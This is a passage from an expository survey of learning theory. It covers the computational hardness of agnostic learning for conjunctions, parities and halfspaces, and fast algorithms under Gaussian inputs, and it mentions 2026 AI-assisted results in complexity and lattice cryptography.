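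The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* states that 3SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis with a subexponential-time algorithm. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that if the result holds, every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis rests on a false premise. Szeider does not judge the proof. OpenAI reports a Lean verification, and Szeider found that the verified statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

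One such bound concerns halfspaces with a *margin* γ, where all but a few examples lie at least a distance γ from the boundary. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Pasin Manurangsi used the hypothesis in 2019 to show that a proper learner needs time exponential in nearly 1/γ² to get within a constant factor of the best error. Their proof no longer establishes that bound. The NP-hardness theorems are unaffected because they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP, and a subexponential algorithm can still take far longer than polynomial time.

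The refutation does not make any real sample easier to fit. Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and he raised it to 96% after the new proofs. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated a solution as hypothetical in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the NP-hardness results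 in this section unconditional. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could maximise agreement for conjunctions and halfspaces, though it would not necessarily be practical.

### Which learners and which data

All these theorems concern the worst case. The hard samples encode networks and logical constraints, and real data such as exam results need not resemble them. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this common criticism and replied that their samples are at least clustered, with a ball around the points with one of the two labels. That makes the samples look less contrived, but it doesn't show that they arise in practice. The theorems also don't apply to a learner that only has to succeed on one known distribution, such as uniformly random strings of bits.

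These hardness results also do not apply to a learner that may return any kind of rule. Each proof uses the form of the hypothesis to extract a solution to the original problem, such as a vertex cover from a list of compulsory modules or a labelling from the heavy weights of a halfspace. A majority vote over thousands of halfspaces, for example, does not necessarily provide either solution.

Estimating how well the best rule fits is hard whatever form the output takes. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples where some conjunction agrees with a fraction 1 − ε of the labels from samples where every conjunction agrees with at most 1/2 + ε. This is a yes/no question, so the result applies to every algorithm. In general, we cannot quickly tell whether a sample was labeled by a conjunction with 1% of the labels corrupted or is one that no conjunction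 fits much better than chance. For the same reason, Ben-David and colleagues concluded that choosing the class that best fits a given sample is computationally hard. But a learner that may output any rule doesn't have to answer this question, because it might predict well on both kinds of sample, and its success would then not distinguish them.

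## Does the hardness disappear if the learner may output any prediction rule?

Suppose a candidate passes by meeting every requirement on at least one of two hidden lists. This rule is a two-term *DNF formula* (disjunctive normal form), and a k-term formula has k lists. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, no fast algorithm can learn k-term formulas if it must return a k-term formula, even when the labels are correct, unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm. With correct labels, a fast algorithm can learn them if it may return another kind of rule.

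For example, one list might require passes in modules 1 and 2, and the other passes in modules 3 and 4. A candidate meets at least one list exactly when they have a pass in 1 or 3, in 1 or 4, in 2 or 3, and in 2 or 4. Someone who meets neither list has failed a module from each, such as 1 and 4, which breaks the condition for that pair. A rule that requires every condition to hold, where each condition offers at most k alternatives, is a *k-CNF formula*. With 50 modules there are only 5,000 possible conditions of one or two requirements. The learner treats each condition as a new yes/no bit and strikes out every one that some passing candidate breaks, as in the fast method for conjunctions.

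The richer class requires more data because it contains more rules. For an error of 0.1 with 99% confidence, the finite-class bound for clean labels gives about 34,700 examples instead of 1,145. Kearns and colleagues used this example to explain why they let the learner choose hypotheses from a larger class than the one it competes with.

### Why a proof against every hypothesis needs random labels

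The NP-hardness results for noisy conjunctions and halfspaces all restrict the form of the learner's output, so lifting that restriction might remove the hardness here too. In one theorem of Kearns and colleagues, the hardness depends on the restriction. They label inputs with a short DNF formula and prove that finding a conjunction close to the best one is hard even for a learner that has been told the formula. A learner allowed to output any rule could return the formula and make no mistakes.

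A proof that learning is hard whatever prediction rule the learner outputs needs labels that no rule can predict. Such a proof compares two data sources, one whose labels mostly agree with some simple rule and one whose labels are fair coin tosses. No rule beats guessing on fresh examples from the coin-toss source, so if a learner always beats guessing on the structured source, testing its output on fresh examples tells the two sources apart. If no fast algorithm can tell them apart, no such fast learner exists.

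This kind of proof needs a problem that is hard on random instances, a stronger requirement than NP-hardness. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that using standard methods to prove improper learning hard from an NP-hard problem would have consequences that most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The results below therefore assume that particular learning, logic or lattice problems are hard.

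### From noisy conjunctions to DNF formulas

Kearns and colleagues proved that a fast learner for conjunctions under adversarial label noise would give a fast learner for DNF formulas with clean labels, even when the number of terms grows polynomially with n. The proof places no restriction on the learner's hypotheses.

Suppose the target is a DNF formula with s terms, and it accepts a fraction p of inputs. The rule "pass everyone" is a conjunction with no requirements, and its error is 1 − p. The terms are conjunctions too. None of them accepts an input that the target rejects, and at least one accepts a share 1/s or more of the inputs that the target accepts, so its error is at most p(1 − 1/s). Whatever p is, the better of these two conjunctions has an error of at most

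(s − 1)/(2s − 1) = 1/2 − 1/(4s − 2).

With ten terms, that is 9/19, or about 47.4%. To a conjunction learner, the DNF labels are this conjunction's labels with 47.4% of them corrupted. If the learner comes within one percentage point of the best conjunction's accuracy, its hypothesis is right at least 51.6% of the time.

*Boosting*, developed by Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund, turns this small advantage into high accuracy. It reruns the learner on reweighted data that emphasise earlier mistakes, then combines the resulting hypotheses by a vote. Each rerun uses a different input distribution, so the argument applies only to a learner that works for all of them.

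The conclusion depends on the assumption that DNF formulas are hard to learn. Researchers have looked for a fast algorithm since Valiant's first papers, but the algorithm that Klivans and Servedio published in 2001 still takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. The reduction also does not show that learning is hard when noise is low, because the best conjunction may disagree with almost half of the labels.

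Improper learning helps to some extent. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed in 2005 that a polynomial of degree about √n, up to logarithmic factors, can closely approximate any conjunction on every input. Their learner finds the polynomial of this degree that best fits the noisy labels and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial's value is above a threshold. For any input distribution, its error is within ε of the best conjunction's. Its running time is exponential in about √n, which is much faster than exponential in n but still far from polynomial.

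### Parities: easy when clean, apparently hard when noisy

Parities are the clearest example of the gap between what data allow and what computation allows. The class of parities on n bits has VC dimension n, so a sample of order n is enough to find the target, with or without noise, if computing time is unlimited.

With clean labels, a fast algorithm finds it too. Take strings of three bits, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ record which bits the target counts. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

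- the string 110 with label 1 gives a₁ + a₂ = 1;
- the string 011 with label 1 gives a₂ + a₃ = 1;
- the string 111 with label 0 gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third leaves a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of the first and third bits. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps for n bits.

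If the first label is flipped to 0, the same steps give a₃ = 0, a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 1, which is the parity of the first and second bits. This rule fits all three examples, but any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the rule is no more accurate than random guessing.

Extra examples would expose a contradiction without showing which equation caused it. Elimination also multiplies errors, because it adds equations together. If each label is wrong independently with probability η, the sum of k equations is correct with probability

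1/2 + (1 − 2η)^k/2.

At η = 0.25, a single equation is correct 75% of the time, a sum of two equations 62.5% of the time, and a sum of ten 50.05% of the time. For n = 1,000, elimination typically combines hundreds of equations, so its output is indistinguishable from a coin toss.

The data still identify the target. On uniformly random inputs, the true parity disagrees with 25% of the labels and every other parity with 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parities, about 22,300 examples are enough to identify the target with 99% confidence. But trying every parity would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts, and drawing 1,000 examples at a time until all of them are correctly labeled would take about 10¹²⁵ attempts.

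Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method that keeps the sums short. It divides the n bits into blocks, finds pairs of examples that match on the first block, and adds each pair, which turns that block into zeros. It then repeats this on the sums with the next block, so each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum. With five blocks of 200 bits, four rounds leave sums of only 16 examples, each with at most one nonzero block. The method then selects the sums in which only one bit is nonzero. The label of such a sum indicates whether the target includes that bit, and at η = 0.25 it is correct with probability 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁷. Getting all 1,000 bits right with 99% confidence by majority vote therefore takes about 80 billion independent sums for each bit.

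In this example the method needs more than 10⁷⁰ steps, mainly because examples that match on 200 bits are rare. Its general running time is 2^(O(n/log n)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, still gives this running time for noisy parities and calls the problem a central benchmark for hardness. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relies on the usual assumption that, for a fixed noise rate between 0 and 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random parity with constant probability.

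Letting the learner output any prediction rule does not get around this assumption, because for parities on uniform inputs, useful prediction is as hard as finding the target. Suppose a learner returns a fast prediction rule h that is wrong on fewer than a quarter of all strings. To learn whether the target counts bit i, we pick a random string, flip bit i and compare h's two predictions. Both are correct more than half the time, and then they differ exactly when the target counts that bit. We can therefore determine each bit by repeating the test with new strings and taking the majority answer. An algorithm of Goldreich and Levin extends the idea to any h that beats guessing by an inverse polynomial in n.

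### Turning an adversary's errors into random ones

When inputs are uniform, learning parities with adversarial noise takes at most polynomially longer than learning them with random noise, the mildest kind. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved this by reducing the adversarial problem to the random one. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that combining their reduction with the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gives a subexponential algorithm for adversarial noise as well.

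The idea is to scramble the examples in a way that preserves the target but scatters the errors:

1. Draw t random strings, and guess the target's label for each of them. There are 2ᵗ possible sets of guesses, and the algorithm tries them all.
2. For each example, toss a coin for every string. On heads, add the string to the input bit by bit modulo 2, and flip the example's label if the guessed label of the string is 1.
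3. Run an algorithm for random noise on the scrambled examples, and keep the parity that agrees best with fresh, unscrambled ones.

The parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities. Therefore, when all the guesses are right, scrambling does not change whether a label is correct.

However, each scrambled input could have come from any of 2ᵗ original inputs, spread randomly over the whole space. The chance that its label is wrong is the average of the adversary's errors over all those inputs. With t = 20, the average covers about a million inputs. At η = 0.25, it typically lies within about 0.0004 of 0.25, wherever the adversary placed its errors. The noise then looks almost exactly like independent coin flips. For a polynomial number of examples, 2ᵗ only needs to be polynomially large, so trying all the guesses remains feasible.

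The scrambling works because adding a fixed string to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random string. Most other distributions lack this property, so the reduction doesn't cover distribution-free learning.

### Statistical queries

The evidence so far depends on unproven assumptions, but for one broad family of algorithms, hardness has been proved without them. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined this family. Instead of looking at individual examples, a learner in it asks for the probability that a labelled example has some property, such as "the mark is above 60 and the label is a pass". The answer may be off by up to a chosen tolerance τ. An efficient learner of this kind asks polynomially many questions about properties that are quick to check, with 1/τ at most polynomial.

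Kearns wanted a general method for handling random noise. Suppose that 40% of marks are above 60, all of them true passes, and that noise flips each label with probability 0.2. The measured frequency of "above 60 and a pass" is then 0.32. If the true frequency is p, the measured frequency is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6p, so the learner can solve for p and recover 0.4. Because a learner can correct statistical queries for noise in this way, any class that is efficiently learnable from such queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise.

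No such correction works against an adversary, which may place all of its corrupted labels on marks above 60, or none of them. It can shift the answer from its true value by any amount up to η. The learner still succeeds if η plus the sampling error stays below τ. It is therefore guaranteed to tolerate adversarial noise, but only at rates that usually shrink polynomially as n grows.

Kearns found that practically every class known to be efficiently learnable from clean data was also learnable from statistical queries. Parities were the notable exception because they are uncorrelated with one another on uniform inputs. As a result, fewer than 1/(4τ²) parities can move the answer to any one query by more than the tolerance τ from a default value. The default is a valid answer for every other parity, so a query that receives it eliminates fewer than 1/(4τ²) candidates. For n = 100 and τ = 0.001,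 that is fewer than 250,000 of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ parities, and the learner would need about 5 × 10²⁴ queries to eliminate them all.

This lower bound needs no assumption about P and NP. It covers methods that work with averages over the data, including standard forms of gradient descent, moment estimation and polynomial regression. It does not cover Gaussian elimination, which learns parities quickly from noiseless labels because it uses each example exactly. A statistical-query lower bound is good evidence of hardness when labels are noisy enough to rule out such algebraic methods, but it doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails.

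### From noisy parities to halfspaces

Kalai and co-authors linked noisy parities to halfspaces. A halfspace can't compute a parity of several bits, but it can predict one slightly better than chance. For three bits, the rule "at most one 1" is a halfspace and matches the parity on six of the eight strings, all except 000 and 111, so it is right 75% of the time. For a parity of 100 bits, a suitable halfspace is right about 54% of the time, and in general the advantage over guessing shrinks like one over the square root of the number of bits. Random noise at a rate of 0.25 halves this advantage, so for 100 bits the accuracy falls to about 52%.

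If a fast learner could always come close enough to the best halfspace to keep part of this advantage, we could test whether the target parity counts bit i by deleting that bit from every input and running the learner. If the parity counts the bit, both labels are now equally likely given the remaining bits, so every hypothesis is right half the time. If it doesn't, the same halfspace still has its advantage, so the learner's hypothesis beats guessing on fresh examples. Running the test on each bit recovers the whole parity.

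If noisy parities are hard to learn, no learner can come within ε of the best halfspace in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, even when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the learner may output any prediction rule. For statistical-query learners, this holds without the assumption, because a learner that succeeded would also do better than guessing on noiseless parities, which the lower bound for parities rules out.

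This argument applies only to learners with excess error of order 1/√n or less, on data where even the best halfspace is wrong almost half the time. It leaves open whether a fast learner could do well when some halfspace fits 99% of the labels.

### Random XOR formulas and nearly perfect halfspaces

Amit Daniely closed most of that gap in 2016, using random XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each specifying the parity (odd or even) of the sum of K variables. If the variables in each equation and the required parities are chosen at random and the list is long enough, every assignment satisfies about half of the equations. *Refuting* such a formula means certifying that no assignment satisfies many more than half. Daniely assumed that no fast algorithm can do this unless the list is very long.

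Each equation becomes an example in a learning problem. The input marks the K chosen variables, and the label is the required answer. If a hidden assignment satisfies nearly every equation, then nearly every label is the parity of the number of chosen variables that the assignment sets to 1. This number is a weighted sum of the input bits. A polynomial in it can change sign between each whole number and the next, so the polynomial's sign can give the correct parity. As with polynomial threshold functions, treating each product of input bits as a new variable turns this rule into a halfspace.

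The polynomial need not match the label at every count. With K = 100 and an assignment that sets half of all variables to 1, the count lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so a polynomial with 30 sign changes fits all but about 0.2% of the labels, and the rest count as noise. The degree grows only like √K, while the refutation methods known when Daniely wrote needed on the order of n^(K/2) equations. For large enough K, a learner running in time bounded by any fixed power of the number of new variables would therefore refute formulas with far too few equations for those methods.

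### Lattice problems and Learning With Errors

Stefan Tiegel reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by assuming that *Learning With Errors* (LWE) is hard, an assumption that underlies much of modern cryptography. LWE resembles noisy parity, but its arithmetic is modulo a larger number q and its errors are small rather than rare. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) describes LWE as the problem of telling two sources of labeled inputs apart. In both, the inputs x are random vectors of whole numbers modulo q. In one, the label is the inner product of x with a secret vector, plus a small random error, modulo q. In the other, the label is random and unrelated to x.

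For example, let q = 17 and let the secret be (3, 5). The input (4, 6) gives 12 + 30 = 42, which is 8 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes the label 9. Without errors, Gaussian elimination would find the secret.

Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and proved that an algorithm for random instances would give a quantum algorithm for certain worst-case lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector. A learner that broke LWE on average would therefore give a quantum algorithm that solves these problems on every lattice.

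Tiegel's reduction uses a continuous version of LWE with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Huang and Juba note that this version is as hard as the original for suitable parameters. In simplified form, a secret direction divides space into parallel stripes with alternating labels. If each stripe is one standard deviation wide, a polynomial with seven sign changes gets every label right within four standard deviations of the centre, so it mislabels fewer than one input in 15,000. Expanding the products again turns this polynomial into a halfspace. Fast algorithms can find stripes this wide, so the hard instances use much narrower stripes and polynomials of higher degree.

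The table lists the assumptions behind each reduction and how well the best rule can fit the labels while learning remains hard. Every result holds for any form of hypothesis the learner outputs, and error is measured against the corrupted labels. In the last two rows, ν and c are any small positive constants.

| Reduction | Assumed to be hard | What no fast learner can do | Error of the best rule |
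|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | Learning DNF formulas from clean labels | Come within ε of the best conjunction | Up to almost 1/2 |
| Kalai and co-authors | Learning parities with random noise | Come within ε of the best halfspace | Almost 1/2 |
| Daniely | Refuting random XOR formulas | Beat guessing by any inverse polynomial, for halfspaces | Any constant above 0, or 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)) under a stronger assumption |
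| Tiegel | Worst-case lattice problems | Beat guessing by any inverse polynomial, for halfspaces | As low as order e^(−(log n)^(1−c)) in the exponent's leading form |

Under Daniely's assumption, no fast learner of any kind is guaranteed to match even 50.1% of the labels when some halfspace matches 99.9% of them. Brute-force search would match about 99.9% on the same data.

The noise rates in the last two rows tend to zero as n grows, although more slowly than any inverse power of n. When the noise rate is of order 1/n, halfspaces can be learned fast by rerunning a learner for clean data until a batch has no corrupted labels. A fast learner that tolerates much more noise has to exploit the input distribution. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) cites Tiegel's theorem in explaining why so much work on halfspaces assumes a particular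 kind of distribution.

### The state of the assumptions in December 2026

None of these four reductions assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's refutation is in *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The most relevant recent news for these reductions is about lattices.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography, written with unreleased Claude models. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The main result is a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, versions of LWE whose inputs have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for digital signatures,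 rely on Module-LWE.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the findings the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(O(log n)) when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. This is quasi-polynomial, slightly slower than polynomial and far faster than exponential. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concluded that these structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

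This algorithm does not endanger the systems in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up needs extremely large components, while the standards use sizes between 256 and 1,024. CIRG estimates that even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, well above what older attacks need, though it expects improvements.

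Tiegel's theorem assumes that ordinary, unstructured LWE is hard. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured lattice systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards these findings together as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Part of this evidence is a failed search for attacks, so it supports the hardness assumption but doesn't prove it.

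*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for certain sizes of q and of the errors. At n = 1,000,000, ln ln n is about 2.6, so the exponent falls only by that factor, ignoring constants. The algorithm contradicts the claim that LWE always needs fully exponential time, but not the weaker assumption in Huang and Juba's work on bell-curve inputs, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−c)) for a constant c above zero.

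The other development builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Nigel Smart's prompting, derives slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured LWE. Its abstract also lists an extension to unstructured LWE but gives a running time only for the structured case. The document describes itself as an exposition for mathematical review and does not claim a practical attack.

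On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found further weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies have not published their methods.

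## How accurate can fast algorithms be when the distribution of inputs is known?

The reductions showing that halfspaces are hard to learn rely on contrived inputs. Daniely's and Tiegel's both treat products of the original coordinates as extra variables, so the examples lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space containing it. When the inputs are known to follow a Gaussian distribution, such samples never occur, and fast algorithms can come much closer to the accuracy of brute-force search.

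The standard case is Gaussian inputs, where each candidate has n module scores drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate passes if the weighted total v·x = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ exceeds a threshold θ. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the total follows the same bell curve whatever the weights are. Many questions about halfspaces in n dimensions therefore become questions about a single number. We write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. As before, opt is the rate at which the best rule in the class disagrees with the received labels.

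### Fitting a polynomial

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave the first learner that comes within ε of the best halfspace in time polynomial in n for every fixed ε. Their method, polynomial regression, has three steps:

1. Choose a degree k, and expand each input into the list of all products of up to k of its coordinates, with repeats allowed. For two scores and k = 2, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².
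2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the smallest average absolute error, (1/m) Σ |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.
3. Choose the number t between −1 and 1 for which the rule "pass if p(x) ≥ t" disagrees with the fewest labels, and output that rule.

The second step is a linear program. Its unknowns are the coefficients of p and one number sᵢ for each example. It minimises the sum of the sᵢ, subject to sᵢ ≥ p(xᵢ) − yᵢ and sᵢ ≥ yᵢ − p(xᵢ), so each sᵢ is at least the absolute error on its example. Since p has C(n + k, k) coefficients, the running time is n^(O(k)).

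For the error bound, suppose that every halfspace c has a polynomial p* of degree at most k for which |p*(x) − c(x)| averages at most ε over the input distribution. Consider first what would happen if we drew t at random between −1 and 1. The rule would get example i wrong only if t fell between p(xᵢ) and yᵢ, which has probability at most |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|/2. The best t does at least as well as a random one, so

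disagreement rate of the output ≤ (1/2) × average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.

Now let c be the best halfspace. Since p has the smallest absolute error of all polynomials of its degree,

average |p − y| ≤ average |p* − y| ≤ average |c − y| + average |p* − c| ≤ 2 opt + ε,

apart from sampling error. The term 2 opt appears because c and y differ by 2 where they disagree and by 0 elsewhere. Halving the total gives opt + ε/2. The other ε/2 pays for sampling error: the possible outputs are halfspaces in the expanded space, with VC dimension at most C(n + k, k), so uniform convergence holds with a sample of size polynomial in n^k and 1/ε.

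The proof works wherever the adversary puts its errors, but it depends on using the absolute error. Flipping a label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but it changes the squared error by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large. For a related method based on squared error, Kalai and colleagues proved only a bound of 8 opt + ε on uniformly random bit strings, which at opt = 0.1 is at least 0.8 and so worse than random guessing.

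### The degree a halfspace needs

Because v·x follows a bell curve, we only need to approximate a jump from −1 to +1 by a polynomial in one variable s, and then substitute v·x for s. When the jump is at 0, the line 0.80s misses the correct value by 0.52 on average, and the cubic 1.20s − 0.13s³ misses it by 0.42. Halving these averages gives excess errors of 0.26 and 0.21. The error falls slowly as the degree rises because polynomials are smooth and have trouble approximating a sudden jump.

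Kalai and colleagues showed that the average squared gap shrinks like 1/√k. The average gap is at most the square root of this, so it is at most of order k^(−1/4), and a degree of order 1/ε⁴ is enough to bring it down to ε. In *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) credit Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson with a better construction from 2010. Its average gap is of order 1/√k, which Michael Ganzburg had shown to be the smallest possible order. A degree of order 1/ε² is therefore enough, and the running time is n^(O(1/ε²)).

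This is polynomial in n for fixed ε, but hardly practical. With 100 variables, and ignoring the constant in the degree, the polynomial has about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ coefficients for ε = 0.25 and about 9 × 10⁵⁸ for ε = 0.1.

A much faster method probably doesn't exist. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis proved in 2021 that statistical-query learners need complexity n^(Ω(1/ε²)), which matches polynomial regression up to the constant in the exponent. For uniformly random bits, Kalai and colleagues used the reduction from noisy parities, which sets ε to order 1/√n, so 1/ε² is of order n. If the exponent could be lowered to 1/ε^(2−β) for some β > 0, noisy parities could be learned in time 2^(O(n^γ)) for some γ below 1, faster than the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

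Polynomial regression outputs a polynomial threshold function rather than a halfspace, so the learner is improper. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) gave the first proper learner for Gaussian inputs with qualitatively similar running time and sample size.

### Surface area and other classes

Pesenti and colleagues extended the better degree bound from halfspaces to many other classes. Their bound depends on a rule's *Gaussian surface area* Γ, which is the limit of the probability of a thin shell just outside the region the rule accepts, divided by the shell's thickness, as that thickness shrinks to zero. For a halfspace through the origin, Γ is the height of the bell curve at 0, about 0.40. A rule with a long, winding boundary has a larger Γ and is harder to approximate with a polynomial.

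The proof first blurs the rule f. It replaces f(x) with the average of f over random points ρx + √(1 − ρ²)Y, where Y is a fresh Gaussian input and ρ is slightly below 1. This changes f only near its boundary, and the average change is at most 2√π × √(1 − ρ) × Γ. Blurring also multiplies the degree-j part of f by ρ^j, so the high-degree parts nearly vanish. Cutting off everything above degree k then costs at most ρ^(k+1). The total gap is at most

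2√π × √(1 − ρ) × Γ + ρ^(k+1).

Setting 1 − ρ = ε²/(16πΓ²) makes the first term ε/2. The second term is also at most ε/2 when k is at least (16πΓ²/ε²) ln(2/ε). For a halfspace through the origin, this threshold is (8/ε²) ln(2/ε), or about 2,400 at ε = 0.1.

Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio had proved in 2008 that degree Γ²/ε⁴ is enough. Like the original analysis of halfspaces, their proof bounded the average gap through the average squared gap. Pesenti and colleagues use squares only for the blurred rule, where little is lost. They describe their technical contribution as minor, since each ingredient was more or less known, but the saving of nearly 1/ε² in the exponent applies to every class of bounded surface area:

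- Polynomial threshold functions of degree r have Γ of order r, so the exponent is about r²/ε². This nearly matches the statistical-query lower bound.
- For rules that require a candidate to satisfy s halfspaces at once, Γ is at most of order √(log s), so the exponent is about (log s)/ε². The lower bound is only about √(log s)/ε.
- Convex sets have Γ of at most order n^(1/4), so the exponent is about √n/ε². The learner is no longer polynomial in n, but it is still much faster than exponential.

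### Accepting a constant multiple of the noise rate

A learner can avoid the 1/ε² in the exponent if an error of a constant times η is acceptable. This suits data with little noise. If the constant is 5, a noise rate of 0.01 gives an error bound of 0.05, but a noise rate of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The simplest fast method averages the vectors yx over the sample and uses the result as the weights of a halfspace through the origin. With clean labels and Gaussian inputs, this average points in the direction of the target's weights. An adversary does the most damage by flipping labels on inputs far from the origin in some other direction, because those change the average most. Kalai and colleagues proved that when inputs are uniform on a sphere, the method's error is at most of order opt × √(log(1/opt)) + ε. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans,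 Long and Servedio, 2009) covers a much wider family of distributions in polynomial time, but its guarantee of error ε requires a noise rate of at most order ε³/log(1/ε), which is roughly 0.0004 at ε = 0.1.

In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) removed both losses. Their learner handles halfspaces through the origin under any *isotropic log-concave* distribution. Such a distribution has density e^(−ψ(x)) for some convex function ψ, and its coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The family includes Gaussians and, after rescaling, uniform distributions over convex bodies.

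Minimising disagreements directly is NP-hard in general, so the learner minimises the *hinge loss*

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ),

where w is the vector of weights and τ sets the scale. This function is convex in w, so a fast algorithm can minimise it. It is zero for examples that lie on the correct side by at least τ, and it grows in proportion to the distance for examples on the wrong side. A single mislabelled example far from the boundary can therefore cost as much as many near it. Minimised once over the whole sample, the hinge loss tolerates a noise rate of only order ε²/√n.

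Localisation discards the distant examples and repeats the fit at smaller and smaller scales. Starting from weights that make an acute angle with the target's, each round does the following:

1. Collect labelled examples that lie within a distance b of the current boundary.
2. Among weight vectors within a distance r of the current one, find one that nearly minimises the hinge loss on these examples, with τ proportional to b.
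3. Rescale the new vector to length 1, and shrink b, r and τ by a constant factor.

Outside the band, the halfspaces still under consideration almost always agree with the target, so few mistakes occur there. Inside it, the learner only needs a small constant error rate. The band's probability is proportional to its width b, so a constant error rate inside it adds an amount proportional to b to the total error. Each round therefore reduces the total error by a constant factor, and about log(1/ε) rounds are enough.

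The learner can narrow the band only until its half-width b is some constant multiple of the noise rate η, because the adversary can put all its errors inside the band. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and η = 0.001. A band with b = 0.1 contains 8% of inputs, so at most 1.25% of its labels are wrong. With b = 0.01, up to 12.5% may be wrong. With b = 0.001, the band contains less than 0.1% of inputs, so every label in it may be wrong.

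Awasthi and colleagues make this precise by showing that the corrupted labels can shift the average hinge loss within a band by at most a constant times √(η/ε), because w·x is typically of the same size as τ for every w under consideration. They prove that for some constant C, if η < Cε and ε is small enough, the learner has error at most ε against the target with probability 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Its hypothesis is a halfspace, so the learner is proper. If the learner can choose which labels to request, the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially in log(1/ε), since it ignores examples outside the band.

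Refitting is essential to this result. According to a 2020 theorem of Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors, cited by Huang and Juba, a learner that minimises a single convex loss of the usual increasing kind cannot guarantee an error below order opt × √(log(1/opt)), even with Gaussian inputs. This is the same extra factor as in the averaging method. Later algorithms extended the constant-factor guarantee to halfspaces that do not pass through the origin, under Gaussian inputs.

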